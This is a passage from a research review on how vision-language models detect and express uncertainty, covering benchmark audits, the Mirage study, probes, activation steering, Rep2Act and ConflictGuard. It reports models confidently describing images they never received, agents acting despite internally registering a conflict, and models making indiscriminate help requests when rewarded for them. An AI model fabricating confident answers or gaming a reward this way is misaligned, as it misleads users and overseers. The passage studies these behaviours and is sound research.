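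Gemini's 0.966 calls for some caution. Its confidence scores fell into two groups: 125 answers with high confidence (95.2% correct) and 148 with zero confidence (2.0% correct). Kumar and colleagues regard this as a real signal, but they also report that Gemini omitted the confidence figure on about half of its calls. If the analysis treated missing figures as zero, the 0.966 would partly reflect how well the scores detect malformed replies. Kumar and colleagues state that they recorded those figures as missing, which is hard to reconcile with having scores for 273 of the 300 items.

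The researchers also used conformal prediction to draw a circle around each click that should contain the centre of the right control 90% of the time. On ScreenSpot-V2, the open models needed circles with a radius of 132 to 269 pixels. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which has high-resolution screenshots of professional software, the radius was 833 to 1,547 pixels. Circles that large correctly indicate great uncertainty, but they cover too much of the screen to help in choosing a control. Using a confidence score to adjust the radius for each screenshot made the circles smaller, for example by 35% for one model on OSWorld-G. For Gemini on ScreenSpot-Pro, circles of fixed radius contained the centre of the right control 88.4% of the time, slightly below the intended 90%, perhaps because the calibration examples didn't quite match the test ones.

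### What closed interfaces hide

Kumar and colleagues could run only eight methods on the closed models because the other 19 need information that the developers don't provide. They report that OpenAI withdrew token probabilities for its reasoning models, Anthropic never offered them, and Google switched them off for Gemini 3. None of the three gives access to a model's internal activations. This is a serious limitation because methods that read those activations came first in 13 of the 16 settings with open models.

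A user of a closed model can still estimate the probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly. If the model gives "on" a 70% chance, the chance that it answers "on" ten times in a row is only about 3%. But asking ten times costs about ten times as much, and repeated answers, like the probabilities themselves, don't distinguish a model that is 99% sure of a doubtful reading from one that is 99% sure of a clear one.

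The test conditions also differ from how people use these products. Each model had one attempt at each click, without tools. GPT-5.4 got 36.7% of the ScreenSpot-Pro items right this way, compared with a published 85.4% when it could crop and enlarge the image. Enlarging the image removes many errors caused by small details, and detecting the remaining errors may require a different confidence score.

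### From a score to a warning

Even a confidence score that ranks answers perfectly doesn't by itself change the model's reply. In the example with a 70/30 split, the reply is still "on", and the user learns of the 30% only if some software reads it and adds a warning.

Models whose stated confidence follows their accuracy more closely don't necessarily decline to answer more often. In WorldVQA, Gemini 3 Pro had a better slope than GPT-5.1 (0.541 against 0.396). When Zhou and colleagues simply asked the questions, Gemini declined to answer 0.6% of them and GPT-5.1 declined 16.3%. Gemini also answered more questions correctly, but it still got more than half of them wrong.

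Seifi and colleagues found that abstentions and confidence scores detect partly different errors. Their procedure, which uses token entropy for short answers and P(true) for longer ones, had an average AUROC of 0.74. They then asked each question again, allowing the model to answer "UNKNOWN", and flagged every answer where it did so. This raised the AUROC to 0.79. Software that relied on the score alone would therefore miss some cases in which the model abstains when given the option.

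The other limitation is that a score applies to the answer as a whole. The 70% in "On, 70%" might reflect the pale switch, small print, an unfamiliar app or a clumsy question. Conformal sets and circles are a little more specific because they show which answers or places remain possible. They still don't identify the cause, so a set containing "on" and "off" wouldn't lead anyone to look for a master setting on another page.

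Someone could trace the cause by editing the screenshot. If restoring the switch's normal colour raised the probability of "on" from 70% to 99%, the pale colour probably caused the doubt, but the person would already have to suspect the switch to try that edit.

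## Audits of the benchmarks themselves

A model that abstains on an unanswerable question may have noticed the ambiguity, but it may also have reacted to a quirk in how researchers built the question or picked the only option that let it avoid answering. A model that describes the ambiguity clearly can still fail because of how its reply is scored. Several groups have checked for these problems, and their results affect how some published scores should be interpreted.

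### Labels that leak

He and Chen tested whether a simple classifier could tell answerable from unanswerable questions without the information needed to judge. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B either the question and any answer options without the image, or the image without the question. They recorded the model's internal activations just before it would have begun its reply, and trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict from them whether the question was answerable. They then tested the probe on items it hadn't been trained on. If a benchmark has no shortcuts, the probe should do no better than chance.

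The table shows the probes' accuracy on VAD-R and three earlier benchmarks of unanswerable questions.

| Benchmark or subset | Question only | Image only |
|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD, all | 90.17% | 54.37% |
| MM-UPD, right option missing | 99.84% | 57.40% |
| MM-UPD, question doesn't fit image | 50.01% | 74.71% |
| TUBench, all | 68.71% | 60.88% |
| TUBench, tables | 50.00% | 99.67% |
| UNK-VQA, all | 54.04% | 52.59% |
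| VAD-R, test questions | 48.22% | 47.56% |

He and Chen attribute the leaks to how the items were made. Some MM-UPD questions are unanswerable because an option was deleted, which leaves a trace in the text. The unanswerable table questions in TUBench have blanked-out cells, which leave one in the image.

A blank cell is real evidence that something is missing, so responding to it isn't entirely a shortcut. But the image-only probe never received the question, so its output couldn't depend on whether the question needed that cell. A model could score just as well by abstaining whenever a table has a gap. To rule this out, the benchmark would need answerable questions about tables with irrelevant blank cells. Similarly, a test built around greyed-out switches would need some screenshots in which the greyed-out control is irrelevant to the question.

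Accuracy above 50% doesn't always indicate a leak. The highest question-only accuracy on any part of UNK-VQA is 61.46%, for images with a masked object. In that part, 496 of the 807 questions are unanswerable, also 61.46%, so a probe could get this score by predicting "unanswerable" every time. The actual probe's average accuracy across the two classes was 49.42%.

These figures also overstate how much leaks matter for an off-the-shelf model, because the probes learned from labelled examples what each clue meant. A model without that training benefits only if the clue has an obvious meaning, as a blank cell does. The risk is greater when researchers use the benchmark to train a model, or to train probes of a model's internal states.

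To keep such clues out of VAD-R, He and Chen started with 30,386 machine-written questions and trained a question-only probe on part of them. They ranked the questions by the probe's loss, −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 1.61 when p is 0.2. They kept roughly the third with the highest loss in each category, 8,357 questions in all. They didn't filter on images, but the photographs are unedited and so contain no traces of masking.

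The final check used the same Qwen model as the filter, so both could have missed clues that this model doesn't pick up. It also covered only the 300 test questions, which left about 240 for training each probe, compared with about 12,000 for MM-UPD. The TUBench table probe reached 99.67% with only about 320 training questions, so the check would have caught a leak that obvious but might have missed a subtler one.

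The filter also makes VAD-R unlike everyday use, because it favours unanswerable questions that sound answerable. Models may therefore abstain less often on VAD-R than they would on a random sample. This bias makes VAD-R more relevant to the backup switch, because "Is automatic backup on?" also sounds answerable.

### Asking for any kind of help

Some tests offer the model an option that isn't an answer. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose such options for good reasons.

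De Min and colleagues adapted seven existing image collections into a test of whether models ask for help. Each item starts with an image that barely shows its subject, such as an object hidden behind blocks. The model can choose one of four names for the subject, answer "I do not know", or make a request, such as asking for the blocks to be moved. A request brings up another image, which may show more. The model succeeds only if it eventually picks the right name. They removed items that the tested models often got right from the first image, which left 7,557 of the 17,909 items.

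The 22 models named 79.8% of the subjects when shown clear images, but only about 17.5% when they had to ask for a clearer view. They may have noticed the problem more often than that, because "I do not know" also counts as a failure. InternVL3-8B, for example, often abstained here, but it abstained on only 8.6% of the unanswerable VAD-R questions when it received no list of options. How cautious a model looks can therefore depend on whether abstention is a listed option.

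De Min and colleagues then replaced the sensible requests with ones from other parts of the benchmark, such as "rewind the video" for a hand-drawn sketch. Of the six models they show results for, three had chosen few requests to begin with, and they now chose them 60% (LLaVA-NeXT Mistral), 86% (LLaVA-OV-7B) and 90% (InternVL3-8B) less often. The other three, which had chosen requests more often, kept choosing them even when they were absurd. LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna's rate rose from 37% to 49%.

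De Min and colleagues conclude that the models more willing to make requests were less inclined to abstain, but no better at recognising what would help. Yet one of these models, InternVL3-1B, had the highest score of any open-weight model (27.1%). Asking for the blocks to be moved reveals the object whatever the model's reason for asking, so the benchmark rewards indiscriminate requests as well as sensible ones. The average score rose to 25.8% when the prompt included a hint that a request might help, but was still no better than choosing at random.

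The absurd requests don't prove that a model registered no uncertainty. Someone who couldn't make out the sketch and didn't want to guess might choose "rewind the video" because it isn't a guess. A stricter control would offer the same absurd requests alongside clear images, which require no request. Some indirect evidence suggests that the models would fail this control. With hints, they kept making requests until they reached the limit in 16.0% of cases, sometimes even after a clear image had appeared.

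Without a list of options, the open-weight models made valid requests in only 0.9% to 10.7% of their replies, and InternVL3-1B did so in 3.9%. An "unknowns" field that offers ready-made doubts would probably make a model look more careful than a blank field would. A designer could check for this by adding an absurd doubt to the list, such as "the video may be paused" for a settings page. If the model selects that too, its other selections are weak evidence of care.

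Rewarding a model for making requests can also lead it to make them indiscriminately. De Min and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and varied the reward for a valid request. When a valid request earned 0.5, the model's average score rose from 11.0% to 37.4%, with about one request per item. When it earned 1, the model averaged 15.1 requests per item and rarely answered.

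### Answering without the image

A model can also do well on an image benchmark without using the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested models without the images. They call a reply a "mirage" if it describes an image the model never received and shows no sign of uncertainty.

Asadi and colleagues first wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to models with no image attached. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 all produced mirages, answers that describe an image they were never given, more than 60% of the time on average. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas. A common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised most models' rates to between 90% and 100%. These results come from the models' programming interfaces, and the same developers'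 chat apps detected missing images more often.

They then removed the images from six established benchmarks. On average, the four models they tested kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. This result mainly shows how much of the accuracy doesn't depend on the images. It is weaker evidence about the models' awareness of doubt, because the prompts for most of the benchmarks told them that they must select exactly one answer.

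The 70–80% also includes lucky guesses. On a test with five options, a model that scores 60% with images and guesses at random without them would still get about 20%, a third of its original accuracy. Asadi and colleagues published enough detail on three benchmarks to correct for this. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the plain ratio, and the second is the ratio after subtracting the chance rate from both accuracies.

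| Model | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 71% / 57% | 67% / 52% | 63% / 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% / 57% | 75% / 64% | 73% / 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47% / 25% | 49% / 31% | 55% / 35% |

The average falls from 63% to 47%, still high for questions about pictures the models never received. Two of Gemini 3 Pro's plain ratios are below 50%, which conflicts with the paper's statement that every model got more of its accuracy without images than it gained from them.

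To clean up the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed about three-quarters of each benchmark, but luck explains much of that. Three models guessing independently among five options would remove 49% of the questions. With images, GPT-5.1 got 15.4% of the remaining MicroVQA questions right, which is below chance. This is probably because the procedure kept only questions that the model had got wrong without the image, and the wording of some of those points to a wrong answer.

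Benchmark builders often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. GPT-5.1 did worse under that instruction than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. Asking for guesses will therefore miss some of the questions that don't need their images. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model reasons differently when it behaves as if an image were present, but they say they haven't identified the mechanism.

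Mirages are harder to detect when there is an image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the reply alone can't reveal one, and compares the model's replies with and without the image. Anyone can do this with the backup question. If the model replies "on, no unknowns" without a screenshot, the same reply with a screenshot is poor evidence that it looked at the switch, although it may have read "on" there. Sending a screenshot with the switch off would help to settle that. Even if the reply changes to "off", the model may have used the position of the knob and ignored the paleness. Testing that would require comparing its replies to a pale switch and a normal one.

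Noticing that an image is missing is also much easier than noticing a problem within it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training ten models to decline when the image is blank or is the wrong one for the question. Before training, the models answered anyway in 45% to 88% of such cases. Afterwards they did so in 3% to 18%, and never when the image was blank. In the remaining failures, the image was the kind the question called for but was the wrong one. The trained models also declined more often when the image was valid.

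### When a hedge counts as an answer

When a model replies in its own words, someone has to decide whether the reply is an abstention. The simplest method is to search for set phrases, as Madhusudhan and colleagues did on MM-AQA. This takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it misses wordings that aren't on the list and can count a reply as an abstention when a listed phrase refers to something else. A judge model can handle new wordings, but its results depend on the rule in its instructions for what counts as an abstention.

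Pramono and colleagues told TRAPSBench's judges to count a reply that hedges but still commits as an answer. Asadi and colleagues told theirs to look for any uncertainty or lack of confidence, and counted a reply as a mirage only if the judge found none. The next table shows how the rules would probably apply to four invented replies about the backup switch. The phrase list used here is short and contains "can't tell" and "not visible".

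| Reply | Phrase list | TRAPSBench's rule | Rule in *Mirage* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Backup is on." | Answer | Answer | No doubt |
| "Backup is on, but the switch is greyed out and may be disabled." | Answer | Answer | Doubt |
| "Backup is on. The master setting is not visible." | Abstention | Answer | Doubt |
| "The screenshot doesn't settle it." | Answer | Abstention | Doubt |

TRAPSBench's rule gives the second reply no more credit than the first, although the second flags the doubt. Suppose a model reads every clear screenshot correctly and, on every ambiguous one, gives its best reading with a specific warning. Its abstention recall is 0, so its PECS is 0, the same as for a model that never warns. If the warnings counted as abstentions, its PECS would be 1.

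TRAPSBench's rule makes sense for a robot that will act on the answer, since a warning doesn't stop the robot, but it is the wrong rule for measuring flagging. Putting plain answers, answers with a specific flag, and abstentions in separate categories would serve both purposes.

The two rules also bias the results in opposite directions. TRAPSBench's low abstention rates may hide some useful warnings. In *Mirage*, even a vague hedge was enough to keep a reply from counting as a mirage, so the rate of more than 60% is stronger evidence that models expressed no doubt at all. (The judge's instructions were not entirely consistent, though, because they ended with a narrower question about whether the reply mentioned a missing image.)

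Other benchmarks use software that extracts an answer in a fixed format. When He and Chen ran UNK-VQA, they marked a reply wrong if their software couldn't interpret it. A careful explanation in the wrong format would therefore be marked wrong whether or not the question was answerable.

### Models that check tests they also take

In all four studies that used judge models, at least one judge came from a developer whose models were being tested. In *Mirage*, GPT-5 was the only judge and also one of the models tested. De Min and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to score replies from Qwen and other models. They cited earlier work as evidence that Qwen3-8B was a reliable judge, but that work was about judging code.

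VAD-R relies on Qwen models at every stage of its construction. One wrote the questions, a second filtered them, and Qwen3.6-27B, which was also evaluated on the benchmark, approved 926 of the 4,066 unanswerable candidates. This filtering partly explains Qwen3.6-27B's high recall under explicit judgement, because He and Chen had already discarded most of the questions whose labels it judged doubtful. However, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 did at least as well, so there is no sign that the filtering gave Qwen a large advantage.

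Qwen3.6-27B might also have made the opposite error, approving a question about a distant sign as unanswerable because it couldn't read the sign itself. A model with better vision would then lose points for reading the sign correctly. About half of VAD-R's unanswerable questions involve regions that are too small or lack detail, so such errors could affect scores.

A human audit is the most direct check on such errors. Of the 100 VAD-R annotations that He and Chen's expert checked, six were wrong and one was borderline. With a sample this small, the true share of correct annotations could plausibly be from 86% to 97%. A lead of two or three points on VAD-R is therefore smaller than the possible error in the labels. And with only one expert, the audit can't show how often careful people would disagree about the labels.

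Pramono and colleagues used the majority verdict of three judges from different developers (Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-VL Instruct and Claude Opus 4.6). Qwen3-VL Instruct was also one of the models being tested, but it couldn't have changed a result on which the other two agreed. All three agreed on 88.3% to 99.5% of items, depending on the task, so favouritism by one judge could have affected at most about 12% of the items on any task.

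Percentages like these can overstate agreement when one outcome is rare. The judges checked for false abstentions in replies about the complete videos paired with the cut-off ones. They were unanimous on 99.3% of items, but nearly all of those replies were plainly answers. Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and it was still high at 0.855.

Agreement between judges shows that they applied the rule consistently, but not that the rule was right. All three had been told to treat a hedged answer as an answer, so they could agree perfectly while ignoring every useful warning. Pramono and colleagues also compared judges with human annotators on what kind of error an unwarranted answer contained. They found 93.1% accuracy, close to the 93.8% agreement between the humans. This comparison did not test whether judges could recognize that a reply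 expressed doubt.

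## Evidence from inside the models: probes, steering and training

When a model returns "no unknowns" for the settings page, the reply doesn't show whether the model missed the pale switch or registered a doubt and didn't report it. With an open-weight model, researchers can look for the doubt in the activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes the input and predicts the next word. They can also change those numbers and see whether the reply changes.

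### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build theirs, He and Chen ran VAD-R's 1,226 training questions through a model and recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before any reply. They then averaged the activations separately for answerable and unanswerable questions. The line from one average to the other is the answerability direction, and a new question's score is the position of its activations along that line.

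Suppose there were only two activations instead of thousands, with averages of (4, 1) for answerable questions and (2, 3) for unanswerable ones. The difference is (2, −2), or about (0.71, −0.71) when scaled to length 1, and the midpoint is (3, 2). A new question with activations of (2.5, 3) differs from the midpoint by (−0.5, 1), so its score is −0.5 × 0.71 + 1 × (−0.71), or about −1.1. The score is negative, so the question falls on the unanswerable side.

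If such scores separate new questions well, the activations contain information that differs between the two groups, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe might be able to read the time on the phone's clock from the same activations, even though the time is irrelevant to the question about backup. The information may also be about something that often accompanies unanswerable questions, rather than about whether they can be answered.

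### One direction for two prompts

Qwen2.5-VL-3B abstained on only 13.3% of VAD-R's unanswerable test questions when given only the image and the question. Using the direction they had learned from the explicit-judgement prompt, He and Chen scored the model's activations under this plain prompt. On 326 held-out questions, the scores at layer 31 separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.900. Activations from the explicit-judgement prompt did only slightly better, at 0.920. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the AUROC at layer 22 was 0.940 with the plain prompt and 0.945 with the explicit-judgement prompt.

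Most of the distinction is already present when the model gets the plain question, so asking whether the image is sufficient doesn't seem to create it. The distinction also appears in the scores the model gives to possible first words of its reply. For the 3B model, a classifier that saw only those scores had an AUROC of 0.907 on the test questions. But the scores seldom differ enough between the two kinds of question to produce a refusal.

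The wording of the questions is an unlikely explanation, since a probe given only the text did no better than chance on VAD-R. The size of the target is more plausible. Many of the unanswerable questions concern something too small to make out, so a probe could identify many of them by detecting that the target covers few pixels. Small size is a good reason for doubt about a distant sign, but detecting it wouldn't help with a greyed-out switch that is perfectly sharp.

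The signal also carries over poorly to other benchmarks. He and Chen trained a classifier on these activations, and its AUROC fell from 0.930 on VAD-R to 0.572 on TUBench and 0.577 on UNK-VQA. TUBench's images of code, geometry and tables are unlike VAD-R's photographs, which may explain part of the drop. But UNK-VQA uses everyday photographs, so if the model had one general signal for insufficient evidence, the classifier should have done better there.

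### Probes that cross between kinds of gap

Pramono and colleagues centred their test on this kind of transfer. Within each of TRAPSBench's four sets, a probe separated answerable from unanswerable items perfectly from the first layer. They don't count this as evidence of doubt, because a probe can score perfectly by detecting the wall that hides the outcome. They therefore trained each probe on one set and tested it on another, since a probe that had learned to detect walls would not work on videos without them.

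They also repeated the test on only the unanswerable items that the model had answered anyway, each paired with its answerable twin. In each table cell, the first AUROC is for all items and the second is for this harder subset.

| Trained on → tested on | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls → cut-off videos | 0.757 / 0.756 | 0.868 / 0.774 | 0.695 / 0.706 |
| Cut-off videos → walls | 0.882 / 0.866 | 0.715 / 0.741 | 0.640 / 0.615 |
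| Walls → false-premise questions | 0.913 / 0.866 | 0.909 / 0.924 | 0.962 / 0.901 |
| False-premise questions → walls | 0.860 / 0.876 | 0.674 / 0.686 | 0.801 / 0.801 |

The second figures matter more because the model never abstained on these items, so a probe can't succeed by detecting an upcoming abstention.

These AUROCs are probably too high, however, because Pramono and colleagues used the test labels to pick the best layer for each pair of sets (out of 37 for Qwen) and reported the result from that layer. The two kinds of item differ so sharply at every layer that an unrelated direction might separate them by chance at one of the layers, and picking the best layer would then produce a high AUROC. For Qwen, the best layer for the bottom row was layer 2, which is early for anything as abstract as missing evidence. Choosing the layer in advance would give a fairer figure.

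### Steering

Activation steering can test whether a direction in a model's activations affects its behaviour. Pramono and colleagues took the direction from answerable to unanswerable items in one set, then added it to Qwen3-VL-8B's layer-20 activations while the model answered questions from another set. The question, the video and the method of choosing words stayed the same, so any change in the reply came from the added direction.

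When the prompt invited "I don't know", adding the direction learned from walls raised abstention from 18% to 90% on answerable videos of chaotic scenes, such as falling dice, where tiny differences decide the outcome. Subtracting it lowered abstention on the cut-off versions, which are unanswerable, from 76% to 0%. The effect reverses with the sign, so the steering isn't just damaging the model until it fails to answer.

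The direction learned from the cut-off chaotic videos hardly worked on the wall set. Pramono and colleagues attribute this to how obvious it is that evidence is missing. A wall clearly hides something, so the direction learned from the wall set might represent missing evidence in general. But a cut-off video looks normal up to its last frame, so its direction might represent something narrower, such as an unfinished event. The two directions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine of −0.05, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle.

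Arranging their results by target suggests another reason. The table shows how often Qwen abstained on answerable videos at the strongest steering they tried, with 50 pairs per test.

| Direction learned from | Chaotic set | Wall set |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 18% | 0% |
| Videos with a wall | 90% | 46% |
| Questions about unobservable details (wall set) | 100% | 48% |
| Cut-off chaotic videos | 70% | 2% |
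| False-premise questions (chaotic set) | 96% | 4% |

(The 46% and the 70% come from a simpler scoring method that searched for keywords.)

All four directions work on the chaotic videos, but only the two learned from the wall set work on the wall set. The wall direction may therefore look general partly because the chaotic videos are an easier target. Qwen answers only about half of the answerable chaotic questions correctly, so it may take less steering to make it abstain there. The results can't be fully explained by how obvious the missing information is, either. When a question asks about a ball that isn't in the scene, the problem is as obvious as any, yet the direction learned from such questions also failed on the wall set. In Gemma, directions from the wall set again did much better overall than those from the chaotic set, but in LLaVA both raised abstention by about the same amount.

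In Qwen, the effect of steering depended on the prompt. Averaged over eight tests, steering raised abstention on answerable items from 11% to 54% when the prompt invited "I don't know", but only from 0% to 1% when it didn't. Pramono and colleagues compare the prompt to a gate that lets an existing signal reach the output. The effect of steering depended only partly on the prompt in Gemma and not at all in LLaVA, where steering raised abstention to 50% with either prompt. It would be risky to assume that closed models resemble any one of the three.

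An experiment by He and Chen also suggests that the signal alone isn't enough. They trained a model so that its scores along the answerability direction under the plain prompt matched those under explicit judgement. The share of questions it correctly answered or abstained on rose from 76.67% to 77.33%, or two more questions out of 300. They also found that changing the prompt moves the activations largely at right angles to the answerability direction.

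Steering shows that adding a direction can be enough to make a model abstain, but not that a model which abstains on its own does so through the same mechanism. Pramono and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the direction could represent a general tendency to hedge. They suggest swapping activations between the two items in a matched pair as a stricter test.

### Training a model to decide first

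He and Chen used their findings to design Rep2Act, a method that makes the model start its reply with a decision to answer or abstain, written as A for answerable or U for unanswerable. A small classifier estimates the probability of A from the activations of several late layers, and the model's own scores for the two letters give a second estimate. For the 3B model, software averages the two. If the classifier gives A a 40% chance and the letter scores give it 70%, the average is 55%, so the software inserts A. The model then writes reasoning and an answer consistent with that letter.

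The training data were VAD-R's training questions plus 3,406 examples from two older datasets. One part of the training widened the gap between the two letter scores. Another made the correct explanation more likely after the right letter than after the wrong one. Adding that second part reduced the share of replies that contradicted their own letter from 11% to under 1%.

Rep2Act raised the 3B model's action accuracy, the share of questions it rightly answered or rightly abstained on, from 56.67% to 86.33%, and the 7B model's from 59.33% to 88.67%. The 3B model's abstention recall rose from 13.3% to 86.0%, but it also went from declining none of the 150 answerable questions to declining 20. If one image in ten were unanswerable and these rates held, about 42% of its abstentions would be right.

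The false abstentions might be rarer in practice. VAD-R's filter favoured answerable questions that sound unanswerable, and on three ordinary image benchmarks the 3B model's scores fell by less than 0.4 points. But the benefit was also smaller outside VAD-R, with action accuracy rising by only about 4 points on TUBench and 5 on UNK-VQA.

Most of Rep2Act's improvement doesn't depend on reading the model's activations. Ordinary fine-tuning on full written answers and explanations, with no decision letter, reached 77.67%, which is 21 of the 30 points gained. At test time, adding the activation classifier to the letter scores corrected the decision on three questions out of 300 for the 3B model and gave no gain for the 7B model. The training may have taught the models to recognise the kinds of gap in VAD-R as much as it taught them to report gaps they already represented internally.

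Training can also make a model abstain too often. In an experiment by De Min and colleagues, the model rarely answered when the reward for requesting help was too large.

### Steering screenshot agents

Huang and colleagues built ConflictGuard for agents that operate phones. It doesn't require retraining the model, and it combines an instruction to check whether the task is feasible with steering that switches on only when it detects a conflict.

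The researchers built the detectors from 600 pairs of feasible and conflicting instructions, 300 for each type of conflict. For each type, they found the main direction in which the activations differ within a pair. When the agent gets a new instruction, software measures how closely the activations align with each direction. If either alignment passes a threshold, the software adds a separate "stop" direction to several layers. Otherwise, the model runs without steering. To find the stop direction, the researchers gave the agent feasible tasks with two forced replies, a stop and a click, and compared the activations.

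The table gives success rates on the conflicts between instruction and screen, then on feasible tasks.

| Model | Conflicts, ordinary prompt | Conflicts, told to check | Conflicts, ConflictGuard | Feasible, ordinary prompt → ConflictGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 1.95% | 4.00% | 66.59% | 74.61% → 71.39% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 5.03% | 23.57% | 42.79% | 77.61% → 76.78% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.64% | 28.38% | 50.23% | 75.00% → 70.39% |
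| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13.16% | 42.22% | 71.17% | 74.22% → 70.78% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.44% | 36.61% | 71.40% | 77.39% → 76.39% |

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often real instructions conflict with the screen. If a missed conflict and a failed ordinary task are equally harmful, ConflictGuard does more good than harm for Qwen3-VL-32B once conflicts make up about 1.5% of instructions. For the 4B model, which loses more feasible tasks and gains less, the threshold is nearly 10%.

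Telling UI-Venus to check barely changed what it did, but detectors using its activations could stop it on two-thirds of the conflicts. The model seems to represent the conflict internally and act anyway. However, the rewritten instructions contain some telltale wording, so the activations may partly reflect odd phrasing rather than a mismatch with the screen.

### Steering selected features

Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, tried a finer adjustment using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of many "features", with only a few active at a time. Using altered questions about photographs, they looked for abstention features, which were more active when LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B correctly chose "Unanswerable" than when it correctly answered. They then strengthened three of these and weakened three features with the opposite pattern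 while the model processed the prompt. The adjustment was larger if the abstention features were already active.

Steering with the selected autoencoder features raised accuracy on unanswerable questions from 33.2% to 50.3% on a multiple-choice version of UNK-VQA, and lowered accuracy on answerable ones from 37.5% to 31.5%. This was a better trade-off than a prompt encouraging abstention, which gave 93.8% on unanswerable questions and 6.1% on answerable ones. But steering the raw activations, without the autoencoder, gave 45.2% and 33.1%, so the selected features added little. "Unanswerable" was also always one of the options, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model would abstain without being offered that choice.

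The gains from steering depended on the type of problem. MM-UPD pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version, and a model gets credit only if it handles both correctly. When the question didn't fit the image, steering raised the score from 53.4% to 57.6%, a better result than any of the confidence measures Hasanov and colleagues tested. When the right option was missing from the list, steering raised the score from 24.6% to 30.2%, but abstaining whenever the model's token probabilities were low gave 41.3%. In these missing-option questions, the image and the question make sense together, as they do with the greyed-out switch. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single internal signal governs abstention.

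### Is the fault in expression or perception?

Pramono and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is "expression, not perception". Their evidence is fairly good for scenes with a wall across them. The probes work on items that the model answered wrongly, steering changes the replies, and inviting the model to say "I don't know" has a similar effect.

The same paper reports much weaker results for gaps that are harder to see. A further analysis classified each video as answerable or unanswerable by which group's average it was closer to at layer 32 of Qwen3-VL-8B. This caught 89% of the unanswerable videos in which a wall hid the outcome, 47% of those in which a bridge hid it, and 34% of those in which the exit of a tunnel was hidden. Among the cut-off videos, it caught 18% of the scenes with falling balls, 8% of those with a seesaw and 7% of those with dice. This method is cruder than the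 other probes, and a badly placed dividing line can miss cases that a ranking would separate. Still, the signal seems to get weaker as the picture looks more normal.

In other tests, asking directly doesn't help. He and Chen had Qwen2.5-VL-3B classify each question in UNK-VQA as answerable or unanswerable, and it was right 52.44% of the time. Calling every question unanswerable would have scored about 54%. The scoring software may have marked some replies wrong only because it couldn't read them, but a model that could detect unanswerable questions and merely failed to flag them unprompted should have scored higher.

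The models' written reasoning also points to a mixture. Pramono and colleagues examined unwarranted answers from models that reason at length and found that 17% to 24% of the reasoning texts expressed a doubt that the final answer left out. The rest expressed no doubt, though the models' activations might have shown some.

When a model misreads the greyed-out switch, its activations might record that the switch is pale but not what the paleness implies, which would be a failure of neither perception nor expression. A probe for paleness would then succeed, while a probe for insufficient evidence would fail. Researchers could test both probes on matched screenshots of the settings page. If neither probe worked, they could first try enlarging the image. If only the paleness probe worked, the model would need to learn what greyed-out controls mean. Steering the model or permitting it to say "I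 don't know" is promising mainly if both probes work.

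## Comparisons of cheaper and costlier models

When a cheap model reports "no unknowns", whether a more expensive one would have flagged the pale switch depends partly on why the cheap model costs less.

A cheaper model may have fewer parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Qwen2-VL, for example, comes in versions with about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters (2B and 7B). A cheaper model may also store each parameter less precisely, which is called quantisation. The 2B model takes up about 4 GB at 16 bits per parameter and about 1 GB at 4 bits, and the 7B model takes up about 3.5 GB at 4 bits. Running a model also costs less if it writes less reasoning before it answers, or if it is given a smaller image, which the encoder divides into fewer patches.

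Names such as "Mini", "Flash" and "Lite" don't show which of these a developer has changed, and the lighter product may also have been trained differently. Comparing commercial tiers can show which product does better, but usually not why.

### Two small models and damaged photographs

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, two open-weight models of about the same size, on 100 photographs of food. Each question offered four dishes to choose from. Ferdous gave the models every photo undamaged and with six kinds of damage, such as blur, glare and low light, each at three levels of severity. That made 19 conditions and 1,900 answers per model. Ferdous then compared each model's stated confidence with its average token probability over its answer.

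Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM often failed to state their confidence. In a trial with five photos, Qwen2-VL gave a readable number every time when the prompt included a worked example, but never with two other prompts. SmolVLM gave a readable number in only one of 15 attempts across three prompts, and otherwise named only the dish. Ferdous therefore measured only token probabilities for SmolVLM.

Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition. On the darkest photos, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, about what guessing would give, but its average stated confidence was still 87%. In many conditions, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The AUROC for its token probabilities was between 0.82 and 0.99, except on the darkest photos, where it was 0.62.

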